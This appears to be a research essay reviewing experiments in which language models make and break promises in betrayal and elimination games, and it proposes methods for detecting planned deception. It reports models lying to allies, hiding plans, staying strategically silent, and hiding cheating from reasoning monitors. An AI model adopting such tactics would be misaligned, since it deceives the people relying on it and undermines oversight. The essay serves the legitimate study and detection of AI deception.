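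Nobody appears to have recorded players' plans in this way in an elimination game. The two closest experiments involve promises but no voting. One uses public announcements, and the other uses open talk in a game about capturing chips.

### A plan, an announcement and an action

In *When Agents Lie*, Shi and colleagues split each round into three steps. Each model first states privately which action it intends to take and adds a few sentences on what it will say and how it will react to the others. The models then make public announcements in a fixed order, so later speakers know what earlier ones said. Finally, each model reads all the announcements and privately chooses its action.

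The same design would work for votes. Suppose each player privately names its intended vote before the private messages begin, and P1 then promises P2 to vote for P5.

| P1's private plan | P1's pledge | P1's ballot | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| P5 | P5 | P5 | Honest throughout |
| P4 | P5 | P5 | Pledge kept, despite a different plan |
| P5 | P5 | P4 | Honest pledge, broken later |
| P4 | P5 | P4 | Planned break |
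| P4 | P5 | P3 | Pledge broken, but not as planned |

Shi and colleagues call the second pattern "intended deceptive", but P1 may have changed its plan before its announcement. This could easily happen in their games, where a model may receive up to four announcements between writing its plan and making its own announcement. In an elimination game with several private chats per round, asking for the plan immediately before each message would be safer.

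Shi and colleagues write that they do not count the last pattern as planned, but their formula would include it, since the formula requires only that the announcement differ from both the plan and the action. This discrepancy makes no difference in games with two options, because a plan and an action that both differ from the announcement must be the same. It could matter in the three games with six options.

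### How many of the breaks were in the plan

The team tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama-4-Maverick in groups of five, using the six games from their one-shot study. Twenty groups played each version for ten rounds, giving 1,000 decisions per combination of model and game. After each round, the models learned what everyone had announced, done and earned. They then rated how much they trusted each of the others, and the software added these ratings to the next planning prompt.

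The first figure in each cell is the share of announcements the model broke when it played with copies of itself. The second is the share of those breaks that Shi and colleagues classed as planned.

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama-4-Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | 97% / over 99% | 27% / 98% | 98% / over 99% |
| El Farol Bar | 49% / 32% | 37% / 74% | 99% / 100% |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | 29% / 4.5% | 62% / 44% | 66% / 87% |
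| Tragedy of the Commons | 74% / 54% | 54% / 89% | 10% / 28% |
| Public Goods | 26% / 92% | 20% / 92% | 88% / 95% |
| Weakest Link | 15% / 76% | 0% / – | 25% / 75% |

Across all 18 combinations, about 79% of broken announcements were planned. The share was 93% for Llama, 74% for Claude and 65% for GPT-5.2. It exceeded 90% in the conditions with the most broken announcements, but in four combinations most of the breaks were unplanned. How often a model broke its announcements also depended heavily on the game. Claude never broke them in Weakest Link but usually did in the Volunteer's Dilemma, and Llama's rate ranged from 10% to 99%.

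The share of planned breaks should be compared with what chance would produce, just as kept rates should. If a player picked its plan, announcement and action at random, half of its broken announcements would look planned in a two-option game. With six options, the formula would class 83% of them as planned, but the stricter rule in the text would class only 17% as planned. The results for the Diner's Dilemma are far too high to be due to chance, but the 75% and 76% in Weakest Link are hard to interpret without knowing which rule the researchers applied.

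GPT-5.2 in the Volunteer's Dilemma is the clearest case of a model breaking pledges without having planned to. *The Structure of Deception* (Shi, 2026), a master's thesis that covers the same experiment, suggests that the model sincerely offered to volunteer, then saw that others had offered too and decided that its own sacrifice was unnecessary. This is reasonable for one player but disastrous if everyone does it, because then nobody volunteers. GPT-5.2's average payoff was −0.73 per round, which means that nobody volunteered in between 15% and 26% of rounds. A player in an elimination game could reason the same way if it promised to vote against P4 and then heard four others promise the same.

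The share of a model's broken pledges that are planned can also depend on which models it plays with. In the Diner's Dilemma, 98% of Claude's broken pledges were planned when it played with copies of itself, but only 45% when it spoke first in a group with four Llamas.

Even a pledge that a model plans to break need not be strategic deception. The Llama groups in the Diner's Dilemma planned to announce the expensive dish and order the cheap one, and nearly always did. Each player earned about 3 per round, compared with 2 if everyone had ordered the expensive dish. It is hard to see what a diner gains by making others expect a larger bill. Ordering the expensive dish earns a player 3.8 more than ordering the cheap one whatever anybody else does, so a self-interested listener would order it whether or not it believed the announcement.

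### Does asking for a plan encourage planned lies?

Shi and colleagues ask each model separately about its action and its announcement, which suggests to the model that the two could differ. Every prompt also tells the model to make a strategic decision that maximises its outcome. The software then shows the model its own plan, such as "announce cheap, order expensive", once before the announcement and again before the action, so the plan may affect the model's behaviour as well as reveal it.

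Shi and colleagues also ran one-shot games without a planning step, in which most models broke promises without showing in their reasoning that they knew it. Shi attributes the contrast to the models now writing their own announcements and having a place to plan. Because the team made both changes at once and also added rounds, the comparison can't show how much the planning step contributed.

A third experiment in the thesis suggests that writing a plan does not by itself lead to planned deception. Shi put models in a resource-gathering simulation, where each had a one-sentence goal and could say whatever it liked or nothing. Comparing private plans with behaviour in the same way as before, Shi classed less than 5% of the deception as planned, compared with more than 96% when announcements were compulsory. These figures probably overstate the difference, because the 96% describes the most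 deceptive games and the figure for GPT-5.2 in the Volunteer's Dilemma was also below 5%. The kind of deception also differed, since the simulation involved no promises and Shi checked what agents said about the world against what they had seen.

When competing agents in the simulation did plan to deceive, they mostly planned to keep quiet. A player in an elimination game could do this by making no pledge to the ally it means to remove. It would then have no pledge to break, so its record of keeping its word would be perfect.

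A direct test would run the same elimination game with and without the planning step and compare how often players kept their pledges. In a third version, players could write plans that the software never showed them again. If players kept their pledges at similar rates in all three versions, the plans would be a reasonable record of what players intended anyway. If players broke more pledges only when they reread their plans, the planning step would be causing some of the deception it was meant to detect.

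### Do all models mean the same thing by an announcement?

Shi and colleagues also mixed models from different companies. In the Diner's Dilemma, a single Llama speaking first among four copies of GPT-5.2 earned an average of 0.82 per round, while the others earned 2.37. Among four copies of Claude, Llama earned 0.02 and the others earned 2.62. Llama did worse when it spoke last and had more announcements to read. In groups of Claude and GPT-5.2, every model ordered the expensive dish and earned 2.

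The researchers conclude that Llama behaves as if announcements were commitments, while GPT-5.2 and Claude treat them as non-binding. In their account, Llama orders the cheap dish because the others said they would, then helps pay for the expensive dishes they order instead.

Their detailed results do not fit this explanation well. Llama gets −1.8 if it alone orders the cheap dish and 2 if all five order the expensive one. Its average payoffs therefore imply that it ordered the cheap dish in about 31% of rounds with GPT-5.2 and 52% with Claude. The other players almost always ordered the expensive dish, so the share of announcements they broke is roughly the share in which they announced the cheap one. That share was 79% for GPT-5.2 and 14% for Claude. Llama thus ordered the cheap dish more often in the group that announced it less, whereas a trusting listener would do the opposite. Among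 its own copies, Llama ordered the cheap dish even though everyone had announced the expensive one.

Llama may still have followed announcements in particular rounds, and models may well differ in how seriously they take promises. If so, P1 might write "I'm voting P5" to report its current preference, while P2 reads it as a commitment. If P1 later voted for P4, it would go against what P2 expected, but P1 would not have lied. Shi and colleagues suggest testing whether such mismatches persist when the instructions state what an announcement means. In an elimination game, the rules could define a pledge and require players to mark each message as a pledge or a provisional plan.

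### Private thoughts in So Long Sucker

So Long Sucker is a four-player game that John Nash and three other game theorists designed in 1950. Players take turns placing coloured chips on piles, and capture a pile by matching the chip below. Anyone who runs out of chips must get some from another player or leave the game. Players need allies to survive, but only one can win.

In a January 2026 experiment described in *We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game*, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-OSS 120B, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 32B played 162 games. They made 15,736 decisions and sent 4,768 messages, and they could call a "think" tool to write notes that no other player could read. In 107 cases, a model's private notes contradicted what it said in public.

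In one of these cases, Gemini wrote privately that it should ally with Blue to eliminate Yellow, "then betray Blue", but publicly told Yellow that the two of them should work together. This is much better evidence of a planned lie than a broken promise alone, if the note came first. If Gemini wrote the note several turns after the message, its plan may have changed in between. The write-up prints the note above the message but gives no turn numbers for either.

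The 107 cases amount to about one for every 45 messages, but this is not a rate of lying. Models chose when to write notes, so many messages had no private note to compare with. The write-up also doesn't explain how its author identified the contradictions or how many involved promises.

Gemini's most distinctive tactic was an "alliance bank". It offered to hold other players' chips for safekeeping, promised to return them once the board was clear, and later declared the bank closed. According to the write-up, Gemini "never technically lied". But the promise was a lie if Gemini already meant to keep the chips, and a broken promise if it decided to keep them later. The public messages look the same either way, so only a note from before the promise could show which it was.

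The experiment also counts 237 "gaslighting phrases", all of them uses of four expressions: "look at the board" (89), "obviously" (67), "as promised" (45) and "you're hallucinating" (36). A player can use any of these truthfully, so the count describes Gemini's style of argument and doesn't measure deception. "As promised" might follow a promise that the player has kept, and "you're hallucinating" might be a fair reply to a model that has lost track of its chips.

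In 16 of the 162 games, four copies of Gemini played one another. The copies never mentioned the alliance bank, but they mentioned a "rotation", in which players take fair turns, 377 times. In the games against other models, there were 12 mentions of a rotation and 23 of the alliance bank. The write-up also reports that each copy won about a quarter of the games, but four copies of the same model would tend to do that however they treated one another.

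The write-up concludes that Gemini cooperates when it expects others to cooperate in return and exploits players it recognises as weak. This may be right, but the copies of Gemini could also have started cooperating by imitating one another. Once one copy proposes a rotation, the other three read it and, being the same model, are likely to answer in the same style. An experimenter could test whether Gemini adapts to weakness by giving it the same messages from partners of different strength.

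A later version of *We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game* reports different results for some of the games. In the longest ones, Gemini's win rate falls from 90% to 70% and GPT-OSS's rises from 10% to 20%, with no explanation. The broad contrast between the two models remains, but the exact figures should be read with some caution.

### Lying and bullshitting

GPT-OSS made and broke promises but never used the think tool in 146 games. The write-up uses a distinction from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt to describe Gemini as a liar, who knows the truth and deliberately misrepresents it, and GPT-OSS as a bullshitter, who says whatever sounds plausible without caring whether it is true.

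For vote pledges, the distinction adds a possibility that the plan-and-vote comparison could miss. A model might write "I'm voting P5" because allies in such games usually say things like that, without having settled on any vote. If it then votes for P4, it has neither carried out a hidden plan nor changed its mind.

However, an unused think tool is poor evidence of this. Models could skip the tool, and GPT-OSS is a reasoning model, which works through a problem before it replies whether or not it calls a tool. Counting tool calls would miss any plan it made in that reasoning. GPT-OSS also won 67% of the shortest games, where random play would win 25%. Luck matters in short games, but a model that didn't keep track of the position would probably not win that often.

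How often a model uses the tool seems to be largely a habit. In later games against people, Kimi K2 recorded 21,040 private thoughts and GPT-OSS recorded two, according to the later version of *We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game*. Kimi won 3.5% of those games and GPT-OSS 2.1%. These numbers are little evidence of whether either model cared if its promises were true.

Researchers could test this better by asking the model in private, just after its pledge, how it expects to vote. A liar should predict a vote that breaks the pledge, and then cast that vote. A bullshitter's predictions should be little better than guesses, and should change when researchers repeat the question. A model that meant its pledge should predict keeping it, even if something later leads it to vote differently.

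### Telling a planned break from the alternatives

Language models allow another test that would be impossible with people. A researcher can copy the game right after a pledge, ask for the ballot immediately, and repeat this 100 times. Suppose P1 has promised to spare P2 with six players left. A random voter would vote against P2 in about 20 of the 100 copies. If P1 votes against P2 in 90, it was ready to break the pledge almost as soon as it made it. If P1 votes against P2 in only five copies right after the pledge but in 85 after the public speeches, the speeches probably changed its vote.

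| Explanation | Evidence in the log | Result of rerunning the vote |
|---|---|---|
| Planned break | A private plan, written before the pledge, to vote differently | Most ballots cast straight after the pledge already break it |
| New information | A message between the pledge and the ballot that gives a reason to switch | The model keeps its pledge until the researcher adds that message |
| Confusion | Mixed-up labels, a target who has left the game, or a misremembered pledge | The model keeps its pledge once the prompt lists the players and pledges correctly |
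| Conflicting pledges | Another promise that the same ballot could not honour | The model keeps this pledge once the researcher removes the other |
| No settled intention | No plan, or plans that do not predict the vote | Ballots cast straight after the pledge scatter across several players |

Conflicting pledges are close to a planned lie if P1 could see the first when it made the second and withdrew neither, even if it hadn't yet decided which to break. Both pledges may have been honest if they came into conflict only because of a later tied vote.

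Confusion and new information could explain some of the results from the elimination games that He and colleagues ran. Weak models seem to have been confused when they voted for players nobody had named. Strong models that switched to another player's target were probably responding to new information. The researchers did not record the models' private plans, so they can't rule out that particular votes were planned.

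A rerun can make a model look honest even if it planned to break its pledge. The prompt for an early ballot contains the conversation so far but may not contain the reasoning behind the pledge, so the model may have lost its plan. A confused model might also vote against its ally in nearly every copy, which would make the break look planned. Researchers should therefore correct the list of players and pledges before the rerun, and call a break planned only if the model still votes the same way.

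The released logs of Murphy's game contain enough material to look for some of this evidence. PXBB, for example, voted against QSZX, which believed the two had a pact. A note of PXBB's plans from the previous round, or its reasoning during their private chat, would be more useful than the explanation it wrote with its ballot.

### Does written reasoning reveal what drives the vote?

All of this evidence depends partly on text that the model wrote, which may be a poor guide to how it chose. Shi and colleagues acknowledge this and call their measure self-reported premeditation. A model could plan to break a promise without writing the plan down, or write a plan that has no effect on what it does next. Shi and colleagues also cite research showing that a model's internal processing can differ from what it writes.

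Shi argues that the rates of planned breaks would stay high under any reasonable assumption about how accurate the plans are, but doesn't test this in the thesis. Readers can partly check it for the two-option games by using the published results to work out how often the final action matched the private plan.

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama-4-Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | 99.9% | 99.5% | 99.4% |
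| El Farol Bar | 62% | 68% | 100% |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | 54% | 64% | 91% |

The plans predicted the orders in the Diner's Dilemma almost perfectly. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, GPT-5.2's plans predicted its actions only slightly better than a coin toss. A written plan is therefore good evidence of intent in some games and weak evidence in others, even for the same model. Voting is probably more like the Volunteer's Dilemma, because the best vote depends on what the other players are about to do. In the Diner's Dilemma, the expensive dish is always the better choice for the individual diner.

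A plan can predict an action without causing it. GPT-5.2, for example, would probably have ordered the expensive dish without any plan. To test whether the plan caused the action, researchers could replace it in the final prompt with a different plan and see whether the model follows the new one. If they changed P1's plan from betraying P2 to sparing P2 and P1 still voted to eliminate P2, the written plan would not have decided the vote. They could also study the model's internal activity, which Shi mentions as a way to detect plans that models don't write down.

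A written plan to deceive is stronger evidence of a planned lie than a missing plan is of honesty. When a model writes that it will deceive P2, sends P2 a false promise and then votes as planned, the most natural explanation is that it planned to break the promise. When it writes no such plan, it may have been honest, or it may have left the plan out. Shi cites evidence that models can learn to hide cheating when developers train them against a monitor that reads their reasoning, so a missing plan could become weaker evidence of honesty as such training spreads.

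A count of written plans to betray would not compare models fairly, because Murphy's logs include a model's reasoning only where its provider exposes it. A model with hidden reasoning could plan as many betrayals as one with visible reasoning, but the count would include none of them.

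## Can broken voting pledges serve as a sign of strategic deception?

Researchers can read the private reasoning of only some models, but the game log contains every model's ballots, which makes broken pledges an attractive warning sign. A single broken pledge is weak evidence of a planned lie, because models also break sincere pledges, and sincere pledges are probably much more common than planned lies. A model's overall rate of broken pledges is more useful, provided researchers can estimate how often it breaks pledges it meant to keep.

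### The case for counting broken pledges

Researchers can compare a model's pledges with its votes without relying on the model's own account of what it did. They need only the messages and votes, which they can collect from any model that can play the game, even if its developer keeps its internal workings secret. They can also repeat the same game with each new model.

Shi found that other ways of spotting deception each failed in some setting. Reading models' reasoning missed promises that they broke without comment. Trust ratings also failed, since Llama's average trust in Claude rose from 2.08 to 3.27 out of 5 during games in which Claude earned far more. Private plans did not reveal false claims that agents made up while writing their messages, and checking only the messages missed agents that planned to say nothing.

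Shi concludes that comparing behaviour with an outside reference point works best. But the thesis compares messages with plans and observations, as well as promises with actions, so comparing only pledges with ballots is a narrower check.

### How many broken pledges are lies?

Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of pledges are planned lies, and that models break 90% of those and 10% of sincere pledges. Out of 1,000 pledges, 50 are planned lies, and models break 45 of them. The other 950 are sincere, and models break 95 of them. Of the 140 broken pledges, 45, or 32%, were planned lies.

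In general, if *p* is the share of pledges that are planned lies, *s* the share of lies that end in a broken pledge, and *f* the share of sincere pledges that break, the share of broken pledges that were lies is

*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

The result depends heavily on *p* and *f*. The table keeps *s* at 90%.

| Sincere pledges that break | If 1% of pledges are lies | If 5% are lies | If 20% are lies |
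|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 32% | 69% |
| 5% | 15% | 49% | 82% |
| 2% | 31% | 70% | 92% |

Filtering out incompetent play can help a lot. Suppose that 57 of the 95 broken sincere pledges came from players that had forgotten the pledge or confused the other players' labels. Removing them leaves 83 broken pledges, of which 45, or 54%, were lies. If the filter also removed nine of the lies by mistake, lies would make up 49% of the remaining broken pledges.

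A filter for confused votes has to rely on evidence from before the vote, such as the model's answer to a question about who is still in the game. A researcher who discarded votes for looking foolish would also discard lies that hurt the liar.

Leaving out weak models is a cruder filter. In the games that He and colleagues ran, removing Gemma3-4B and Qwen2.5-3B would lower the share of broken voting calls from 17% to about 13%, but it would also remove any lies those two models told.

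How strongly a broken pledge suggests deception also depends on the type of pledge. Suppose that sincere players break their word only when they lose track of the game and vote at random, which happens on 10% of their ballots. With six players left, a random vote breaks a protection pledge 20% of the time and a target pledge 80% of the time, so sincere players break 2% of their protection pledges and 8% of their target pledges. If 5% of each type are planned lies, 70% of broken protection pledges would be lies, compared with 37% of broken target pledges. With three players left, 49% of broken pledges of either type would be lies.

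These calculations concern individual pledges. To compare models, a researcher could instead estimate how many of each model's pledges are lies. If *b* is the share of all pledges that break, rearranging the same quantities gives

*p* = (*b* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

With *b* at 14%, *f* at 10% and *s* at 90%, this gives the original 5%. If *f* were 12%, the result would be 2.6%, and if it were 8%, 7.3%. Two models with the same rate of broken pledges could therefore differ greatly in honesty, and the ballots alone can't show which one is more honest.

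### Promises with a way out

A player that wants to deceive without breaking a pledge can hedge. *Malleable Lies* (Turmunkh, van den Assem and van Dolder, 2019) studied how people do this in the final of the British television show *Golden Balls*. Two contestants talk freely, then each chooses whether to split or steal a jackpot that averages more than $20,000. If both split, they share the money. If only one steals, that contestant takes everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything.

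The researchers expected that contestants who planned to steal would prefer statements they could later defend as true. An earlier version of the study, in Turmunkh's *Ambiguity in Social Dilemmas* (2017), gives the results for 564 contestants in 282 episodes.

| What the contestant said | Example | Later chose to split |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit, unconditional promise | "I will split" | 66% |
| Implicit, unconditional statement | "I came here to split" | 58% |
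| Explicit, conditional promise | "I will split if you split" | 59% |
| Implicit, conditional statement | "I want us to split" | 48% |
| None of these | – | 32% |

Many contestants made more than one kind of statement, so the groups overlap, and only 39 made an explicit conditional promise. After adjusting for this overlap and for contestants' backgrounds, the researchers found that an explicit, unconditional promise raised the predicted chance of splitting by 22 percentage points, and an implicit, unconditional statement raised it by 12. Conditional statements made no reliable difference. *A Public Dilemma* (Belot, Bhaskar and van de Ven, 2006) also found that promises predicted cooperation in a television game.

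The wording of a statement doesn't perfectly predict whether a contestant will split. Contestants who said something like "It is not in my nature to steal" were about as likely to split as those who promised outright, although only 27 contestants made such statements. Contestants did not split more often when their opponent had made a firm promise, so they may not have recognised which statements were reliable.

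Among contestants who gave no signal that they would split, 68% stole, and none of them broke a promise. If models hedge for similar reasons, counting only plain promises will select the statements they are most likely to keep.

Some planned lies are also harmless. *How Lies Induced Cooperation in "Golden Balls"*, by Brams and Mor, analyses an episode of the game show in which one contestant lied about what he intended to do and both ended up choosing to split the jackpot. Turmunkh left out what appears to be the same episode, in which a finalist announced that he would steal and share the money afterwards. He broke his word by splitting, but his opponent still got half the jackpot.

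Language models also seem to prefer vague or misleading talk to outright lies. In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) had Llama 3.2 play every role in 1,100 games of Among Us, in which secret impostors hide among the crew. The impostors mostly gave vague or hedged answers and rarely told outright falsehoods. Nearly everything the players said was a request or suggestion, so there would have been few pledges to count.

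Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2026), in *LieCraft*, found the same pattern across 12 models in a card game with hidden saboteurs. Outright falsehoods made up at most 9% of any model's successful deceptive speech, and most models used none. The models mainly tried to influence other players or shift blame. In an elimination game, a player could similarly tell P2 that P4 has been asking questions about P2, which could be true and still lead P2 to vote against a harmless player.

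### Silence

Counting broken promises can miss much of the deception, as results from Casey and colleagues show. In Four Bridges, an agent scores most by having a food room to itself and loses a point if it enters the deadly room. Across 392 runs with eight frontier models, the agent that knew which room was deadly behaved deceptively in 73%, or about 286 runs. The researchers classed only three of these as offering to take the deadly room and then going elsewhere, the category closest to a broken pledge. Each run received only one label, so others may also have contained such an offer.

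Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 usually proposed the deadly room to someone else. Grok 4.6 most often stayed silent or endorsed a plan that put another agent there. Casey and colleagues count this as deception because the agent neither shares its knowledge nor uses it to help the others. Some of these runs would not count as deception under a definition that requires a false statement.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, measured planned silence in the resource-gathering simulation from Shi's thesis. Four copies of GPT-5.4, set to low reasoning effort, gathered resources around a settlement that used one unit of food and one of water each round. Each agent could see events only in its own region. In each of the ten rounds, every agent wrote a private plan, had the option to send one public and one private message, and then chose an action. The instructions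 never mentioned deception or honesty.

In some groups, every agent's goal was to keep the settlement alive. In others, every agent tried to finish with the most resources. Mixed groups had agents with each of these goals, plus one that only had to visit every region. Each kind of group played 50 games, for a total of 6,000 agent-rounds. The researchers checked messages against what the sender had seen, and a language model judged whether the sender's private plan already contained the deception.

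| Group | Messages classed as deceptive | Agent-rounds with planned deception | Agent-rounds with unplanned deception | Planned cases with no deceptive message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared goal | 29% | 5% | 20% | 61% |
| Mixed goals | 19% | 10% | 12% | 85% |
| Competing | 22% | 25% | 6% | 93% |

In this simulation, competing agents planned deception in a quarter of their rounds, but nearly always carried it out by withholding something. They sent fewer than half as many messages as agents with a shared goal. A check limited to messages would therefore have found planned deception in less than 2% of their rounds. Agents could make promises in their messages, but the main measures did not test whether they kept those promises.

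The high fabrication rate for agents with a shared goal is less alarming than it looks, because the classifier labelled any claim about a region the sender had never visited as a fabrication, even if another agent had accurately reported it. Agents that work together have more reason to pass on such reports, and they have more reports to pass on as the game continues. This could explain some of the rise in fabrication over the ten rounds, which the researchers link to growing pressure on the settlement.

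Private messages were deceptive more often than public ones in all three kinds of group. The gap was widest among competing agents, where 44% of private messages and 16% of public ones were deceptive, although these agents sent only 87 private messages. This fits the expectation that private pledges are less reliable, but it comes from one model's reports about resources.

Silence in an elimination game is even harder to interpret. A player doesn't have to announce its vote, and an ally that hears nothing may not have formed a false belief. The clearest case of deception would be a player that planned to keep P2's trust by avoiding the subject of the vote. Without such a plan, the player may have had nothing to say.

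### Does betrayal in a game predict deception elsewhere?

The rules of *Survivor* and similar games allow players to vote out their allies, and every player knows that this might happen. Olson and colleagues use the term "magic circle" for a setting whose rules suspend normal social obligations, and argue that models behave artificially when they recognise one. By this argument, a broken pledge is weak evidence about a model's honesty at work, just as a poker bluff is weak evidence about a person's.

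A planned lie in a game still shows that the model can deceive and is willing to when it has an incentive, and a developer would want to know both. But nobody appears to have tested whether broken voting pledges predict deception in settings where people expect honesty.

*LieCraft* partly tests this. At the start of each mission, every player secretly chooses to cooperate or to sabotage the group. Olson and colleagues used the same rules with ten different stories, including a fantasy quest, a hospital allocating care and an insurer handling claims. The table compares how often four models chose to cooperate in the fantasy version with their average across the other nine.

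| Model | Fantasy version | Other nine themes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5 | 12% | 85% |
| Gemma3-27B | 85% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13% | 20% |

The fantasy version would have correctly flagged Gemini as unusually willing to deceive. It would also have flagged Qwen2.5, which mostly cooperated elsewhere, and missed Gemma3-27B, which cooperated only 12% of the time in the policing theme. Across all 12 models, the Spearman correlation between the two columns is only 0.03, but with so few models this estimate is rough, and the true relationship could be moderately strong.

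The results only partly support the magic-circle objection. Claude and Qwen2.5 sabotaged more in the game-like version, but Gemma3-27B sabotaged more under several realistic themes. All ten versions also award points, and one reverses the morals so that cooperating means completing a criminal job. Choosing the saboteur's role also differs from breaking a promise. Even so, if changing the story can change the models' ranking this much, a ranking from one elimination game is a poor basis for predicting how they will behave at work.

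Evidence from people is mixed. *Split or Steal?* (van den Assem, van Dolder and Thaler, 2012) found that *Golden Balls* contestants who lied about their hidden balls in the early rounds were neither significantly more nor less likely to steal in the final. By contrast, *Cheating in the Lab Predicts Fraud in the Field* (Dai, Galeotti and Villeval, 2016) reports such a link in an experiment on public transport.

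*"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2026) reports that narrow training in traits such as narcissism and psychopathy raised the share of self-serving lies in a separate task from 34% to about 48%. A common cause can therefore affect honesty in more than one setting, but this result doesn't show that ordinary differences between models in a game have such a cause.

### Low stakes and suspected tests

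Game points may matter too little to show what a model would do for a larger reward. When Olson and colleagues multiplied all the rewards by ten, most of the open models they tested changed their choice of role only slightly, but the larger rewards were still only points. In *Golden Balls*, where contestants played for real money, cooperation varied little with the size of the jackpot, except that contestants cooperated more for the smallest sums.

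When Casey and colleagues raised the stakes for the other players by telling the informed agent that the deadly room was permanently fatal, only one of the eight models changed its behaviour. When they told everyone that one player knew which room was deadly, deception collapsed in six models. The agents may not have taken a death in a simulated world seriously, but they responded when others had reason to suspect them. An elimination game with secret ballots may therefore produce more broken pledges than one that publishes each vote.

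A model that suspects a test could distort the results in either direction. It might keep its promises because it expects researchers to read the log, or break them because it thinks a good contestant should. Renaming the game might not prevent this, since private chats followed by a vote to remove someone are easy to recognise.

### Looking inside the model

Measures of a model's internal activity could in principle detect a lie before the vote. DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested one such method in *The Secret Agenda*, using a scripted transcript of a political game in which the model was secretly the Fascist leader. The other players demanded to know its side just before a vote that it could win by lying.

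All 38 models lied at least once. This result is weaker than it sounds, because the prompt told the models to play ruthlessly to win and some had up to 30 trials. A model that lied 10% of the time would have a 96% chance of lying at least once in 30 trials. Grok 3 lied in two of its ten trials. The researchers lost many of their records when a hosting service closed.

The team then used sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's internal activity into thousands of features. Another language model had labelled each feature with a guess at its meaning. In Gemma 2, most of the features labelled as deception stayed inactive while the model lied. Llama 3.3 70B still lied when the team turned more than 100 deception-related features up or down. The labels may have been wrong, or the model may represent lying through many features at once.

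Unlabelled features did better in a second task about insider trading, where their overall pattern separated responses that made the trade from those that refused. But the features that best distinguished the two groups in the smaller model concerned quantities, securities regulation, financial transactions and code for executing trades. These features may have detected text about making a trade rather than any intention to deceive.

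Methods that learn from known examples look more promising than ready-made labels. *Do LLMs Strategically Reveal, Conceal, and Infer Information?* (2025) found that when models were instructed how much to conceal in a word game, the degree of concealment lay along a single direction in their internal activity. Moving the activity further along that direction made the models conceal more. Casey and colleagues used a similar method to push Qwen3.6-27B towards honesty, which reduced its deception in Four Bridges to 0%, compared with 6% after training for honesty.

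Making a model more honest is different from detecting when it is lying, and these methods need access to the model's internals. Pledges and ballots could help test them on open models. A useful internal measure, taken when the model writes a pledge, should predict whether it will break that pledge more accurately than the pledge's wording does.

### A protocol for testing the measure

A better experiment would estimate how often players break sincere pledges instead of assuming a figure. It would count only pledges made in private messages and compare public statements separately. Labellers would mark each pledge as explicit or implicit and as conditional or unconditional, as with statements in *Golden Balls*. They would also record private chats in which a player made no pledge, so that a model could not look honest just by making few pledges.

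Players would privately name their intended vote before every message in only half of the games, to check whether the planning step itself changes their behaviour. The plans would be evidence of intent but would not prove it. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) warns that private logs do not give direct access to a stable state of mind.

Next, the software would make two copies of the game after each pledge and replay the vote in both, removing the incentive to betray from only one. In that copy, a notice would tell P1 that it will receive the same prize whoever leaves. The other copy would include a notice of similar length that leaves the rewards unchanged. If P1 broke 14% of its pledges with the incentive and 10% without it, the 10% would serve as an estimate of *f*. The four-point gap would include both planned lies and sincere promises that P1 abandoned when it saw an advantage.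 The recorded plans would help separate the two.

A comprehension check would run in another copy, so that the questions could not remind P1 of its promises before the real vote. It would ask P1 who remains, what it has promised to whom, and what happens if P2 leaves. Researchers should also swap the players' labels and see whether the vote follows the player or the label. *Exploitation Without Deception* (2026) reports on a model that seemed to send strategic lies but kept recommending Option B even after the researchers swapped the payoffs. When allowed to explain itself, the model claimed that one outcome was better for it on items where both options paid it the same.

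Researchers should report results for all pledges and, separately, for pledges from players that passed the check. A model that rarely passes should not receive an honesty score. To test transfer, researchers could fix the scoring rules in advance, then have the same models make promises and keep or break them in a work task, such as a committee choosing which project to cut.

Researchers should report chance-corrected rates for each number of players left, which requires many games. A study needs about 1,300 independent pledges with plans and 1,300 without to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in broken pledges from 14% to 18%. If each game has 25 pledges whose outcomes have a correlation of 0.1, that means about 180 games of each kind. Only about three of those pledges come when three players are left, so detecting the same rise at that stage would take about 525 games of each kind,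 slightly more in total than the 999 Murphy released.
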